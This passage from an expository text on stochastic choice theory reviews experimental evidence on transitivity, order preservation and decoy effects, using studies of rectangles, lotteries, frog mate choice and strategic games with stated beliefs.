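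That conclusion does not establish order preservation, because Jim's advisor would pass the test too. Anyone who defends her by saying that her tastes change concedes that no fixed utilities explain all her choices. An observer who knows where she teaches each day can still treat her as a reasonable user by assigning separate utilities to each day. With more than two places to choose from, she would satisfy only the weak version of order preservation, since she never takes her second choice. Without knowing where she teaches that day, the observer can't tell which place would suit her.

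### Similar options are easier to compare

The evidence against strong stochastic transitivity is much firmer. In 1969, Tversky and J. Edward Russo showed pairs of rectangles to prison inmates in Michigan and asked which had the larger area, a question with a measurable right answer. Of three rectangles that He and Natenzon describe, the first was slightly larger than the other two, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85 percent of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67 percent over the one with a very different shape.

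He and Natenzon found the same pattern in two other settings. In a 2012 experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, 21 male students at Caltech chose between lotteries. The experimenters adjusted a risky lottery and a safer one for each student until he picked them about equally often. They then made some copies of the safer lottery slightly better and others slightly worse. Lea and Ryan (2015) studied female túngara frogs, which choose mates by the males' calls. In the table, "first", "second" and "third" refer to the three options in each comparison.

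| Comparison | First over second (%) | Second over third (%) | First over third (%) | Strong transitivity requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger rectangle, similar shape, different shape | 85 | 50 | 67 | at least 85 |
| Improved safer lottery, safer, risky | 95 | 50 | 78 | at least 95 |
| Risky lottery, safer, worsened safer | 50 | 96 | 67 | at least 96 |
| Three frog calls | 63 | 84 | 69 | at least 84 |

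All four comparisons violate strong transitivity, which rules out Bradley-Terry and every other model that applies a link function to utility differences. They also violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, since Luce's rule reduces to Bradley-Terry for pairs. But in each row the third figure is above the smaller of the first two, so moderate transitivity holds.

None of the comparisons violates order preservation, and the first three test it with options whose order the experimenters partly knew. The inmates usually picked the larger rectangle, and split their choices evenly between the two equal ones. The students almost always picked the better of two similar lotteries. If the safer and risky lotteries are equally good, a reasonable student must also favor the improved copy over the risky lottery, and the risky lottery over the worsened copy. The students chose the improved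 copy 78 percent of the time in the first case, and the risky lottery 67 percent of the time in the second. But the figures are averages over several people, and we have no independent measure of which frog call is best.

He and Natenzon cite a 1992 assessment by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that people frequently violate strong transitivity but often satisfy the weak and moderate versions, with a few exceptions.

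The Chatbot Arena votes discussed earlier show a similar effect for closely related AI models, but the average person cast too few votes to test whether their judgments are transitive.

### What a new option does to the others

Choices from pairs can't show whether a user's order stays the same when the menu grows. The classic experiments on this question add a *decoy* to a choice between A and B. The decoy is worse than A in every respect but not worse than B in every respect. Almost nobody picks it, but Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982 that adding one increased the share of people who chose A.

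A random utility model can't produce this effect, because a new option can never make A win where it would have lost. Whether the effect also violates order preservation depends on its size. The table gives hypothetical examples in which A starts with 40 percent and B with 60.

| New option | A, B and the new option (%) | Constant odds of A to B | Random utility | Order of A and B preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
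| Unrelated to either | 32, 48, 20 | yes | possible | yes |
| Decoy with a small effect | 45, 53, 2 | no | impossible | yes |
| Decoy with a large effect | 52, 46, 2 | no | impossible | no |
| Copy of B | 40, 30, 30 | no | possible | no |

A reasonable user could show the small decoy effect, even though it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives and rules out every random utility model. The effect of the copy of B, like that of the second bus in the earlier example, fits a random utility model, but a reasonable user could not show it because it makes A more popular than B. To test order preservation, an experimenter therefore has to check whether the order of A and B reversed, not just whether A gained.

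Pooling people with different tastes can explain the last row, but it can't explain either decoy row if each person follows a random utility model. Adding an option can't raise the probability that any of these people chooses A, so it can't raise A's share of the pooled choices.

Another explanation is that the menu gives the shopper information. A shopper who reads that one toaster scores 7 for durability and another scores 5 may not know whether two points matter. A third toaster that scores 4 gives the shopper some idea of the range and makes 7 look better. The toasters are as good as before, so if the order reverses, the shopper favored the worse toaster in at least one of the two menus, though the choices alone don't show which.

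Later experiments suggest that the decoy effect depends on this kind of presentation. In 2014, Frederick, Lee and Baskin reported that it typically disappeared when people could taste a drink instead of reading a score for it, or when a photograph showed even one of the attributes, such as the quality of a hotel room. This fits the idea that people use the menu to interpret unfamiliar numbers, but doesn't prove that they do. Decoys are therefore a bigger problem for an observer who learns from comparisons of specification sheets than for one who learns from choices between things people have tried.

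### Games with known payoffs

In a game, the experimenter sets the payoffs and can therefore calculate which action was best against the other players' actual behavior. Pooling the players' choices is also less of a problem, because if all players face the same expected payoffs and each preserves order, their combined choices preserve it too.

Melo and colleagues had 96 students at the University of California, Irvine, play a card-matching game with three actions per player. The game had four versions, which differed only in the row player's payoffs, and each student played two or four of them. The students played both roles, against a new random opponent each round. Melo and colleagues then tested whether the students' choices satisfied cyclic monotonicity, a condition that every random utility model meets if its noise stays the same across games.

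The pooled data failed the test, with a statistic of 68.2 against a critical value of 30.0. All of the failure came from the Row role. For individual students, the test rejected the condition in 29 of 96 cases at the 5 percent level, when about five would be expected by chance. Melo and colleagues emphasize that the test did not reject the condition for most students, but this is weak evidence that the condition holds because each student played a version only 10 or 20 times. Allowing for risk aversion made little difference.

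A player can fail this test and still be reasonable, because order preservation does not imply cyclic monotonicity. The published averages allow a direct check of order preservation, however. In the Column role, the three actions were in the right order in three of the four versions. In the Row role, they were in the right order in only one. The fourth version has the largest discrepancy:

| Row's action | Average payoff against actual play | Share of choices (%) |
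|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8 | 47.3 |
| 2 | 19.7 | 22.0 |
| J (the joker) | 17.3 | 30.7 |

Row players chose their best action least often. They favored action 1, which had a higher payoff in this version than in the first, but it paid most against an action that Column players rarely chose. A Row player who expected all three Column actions to be equally likely would have valued action 1 at 20 and each of the others at 16.7. The mistake may therefore have been in the players' beliefs and not in how they acted on them.

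To separate the two, an experimenter has to ask players what they believe. Melo and colleagues did this in some rounds, but without paying for accurate answers. Friedman and Ward (2019) added that payment in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*. Their experiment had 164 participants, mostly students at Columbia and Barnard, and 110 of them stated beliefs about their opponents. Each played six versions of the game below, with X equal to 80, 40, 10, 5, 2 or 1. In the second part, they stated a belief and chose an action five times for each version. They received no feedback, so they could not learn from the results. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

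| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays U | X, 0 | 0, 20 |
| Player 1 plays D | 0, 20 | 20, 0 |

Player 2 does better with L whenever the probability of U is below one half. Across the whole range of stated beliefs, Friedman and Ward could not reject order preservation for these players. They also found strong evidence of responsiveness. A one-point change in belief changed the probability of choosing an action by 0.4 to 1 percentage points. This held even for beliefs at least 30 points away from one half, where a small change does not affect which action is better. A constant-error user would not respond to such a change, so this result counts against any model in which only the ranking of actions matters.

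When the same person faced the same version of the game five times, their highest and lowest stated beliefs differed by more than 20 percentage points on average. In the 2024 version of the paper, Friedman and Ward estimate that this variation explains players' actions about as well as random errors in acting on a belief. Much of what looks like careless choice may therefore come from changes in how good the options seem at the time.

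For player 1, the 2019 version of the paper reports significant violations of order preservation in all six games, over ranges of belief 5 to 30 percentage points wide. These ranges included many of the beliefs that players held. For example, when X is 80, U has the higher expected payoff if the probability of L is above 20 percent, but players took U more than half the time only when they put that probability above about 35 percent.

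The 2024 version interprets the same experiment differently: the results make sense if each extra point is worth less to a player than the last. A tipping point of 35 percent would follow if 80 points were worth only about 1.9 times as much as 20 points, instead of four times. When Friedman and Ward fitted a single parameter for this effect to all six games, the violations disappeared. One parameter can't fit just any set of six tipping points, so the fit supports the explanation, although the parameter comes from the same choices it is meant to explain.

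However, each point was worth a 1 percent chance of winning 10 dollars, not a sum of money. A player who thinks L has a probability of 30 percent would expect a 24 percent chance of winning with U and a 14 percent chance with D. Anyone with that belief who wants the 10 dollars does better with U, whatever their attitude to risk. If true utility is the chance of winning the prize, player 1 violated order preservation over these ranges of belief. Players count as reasonable only if true utility is the value they placed on the points themselves.
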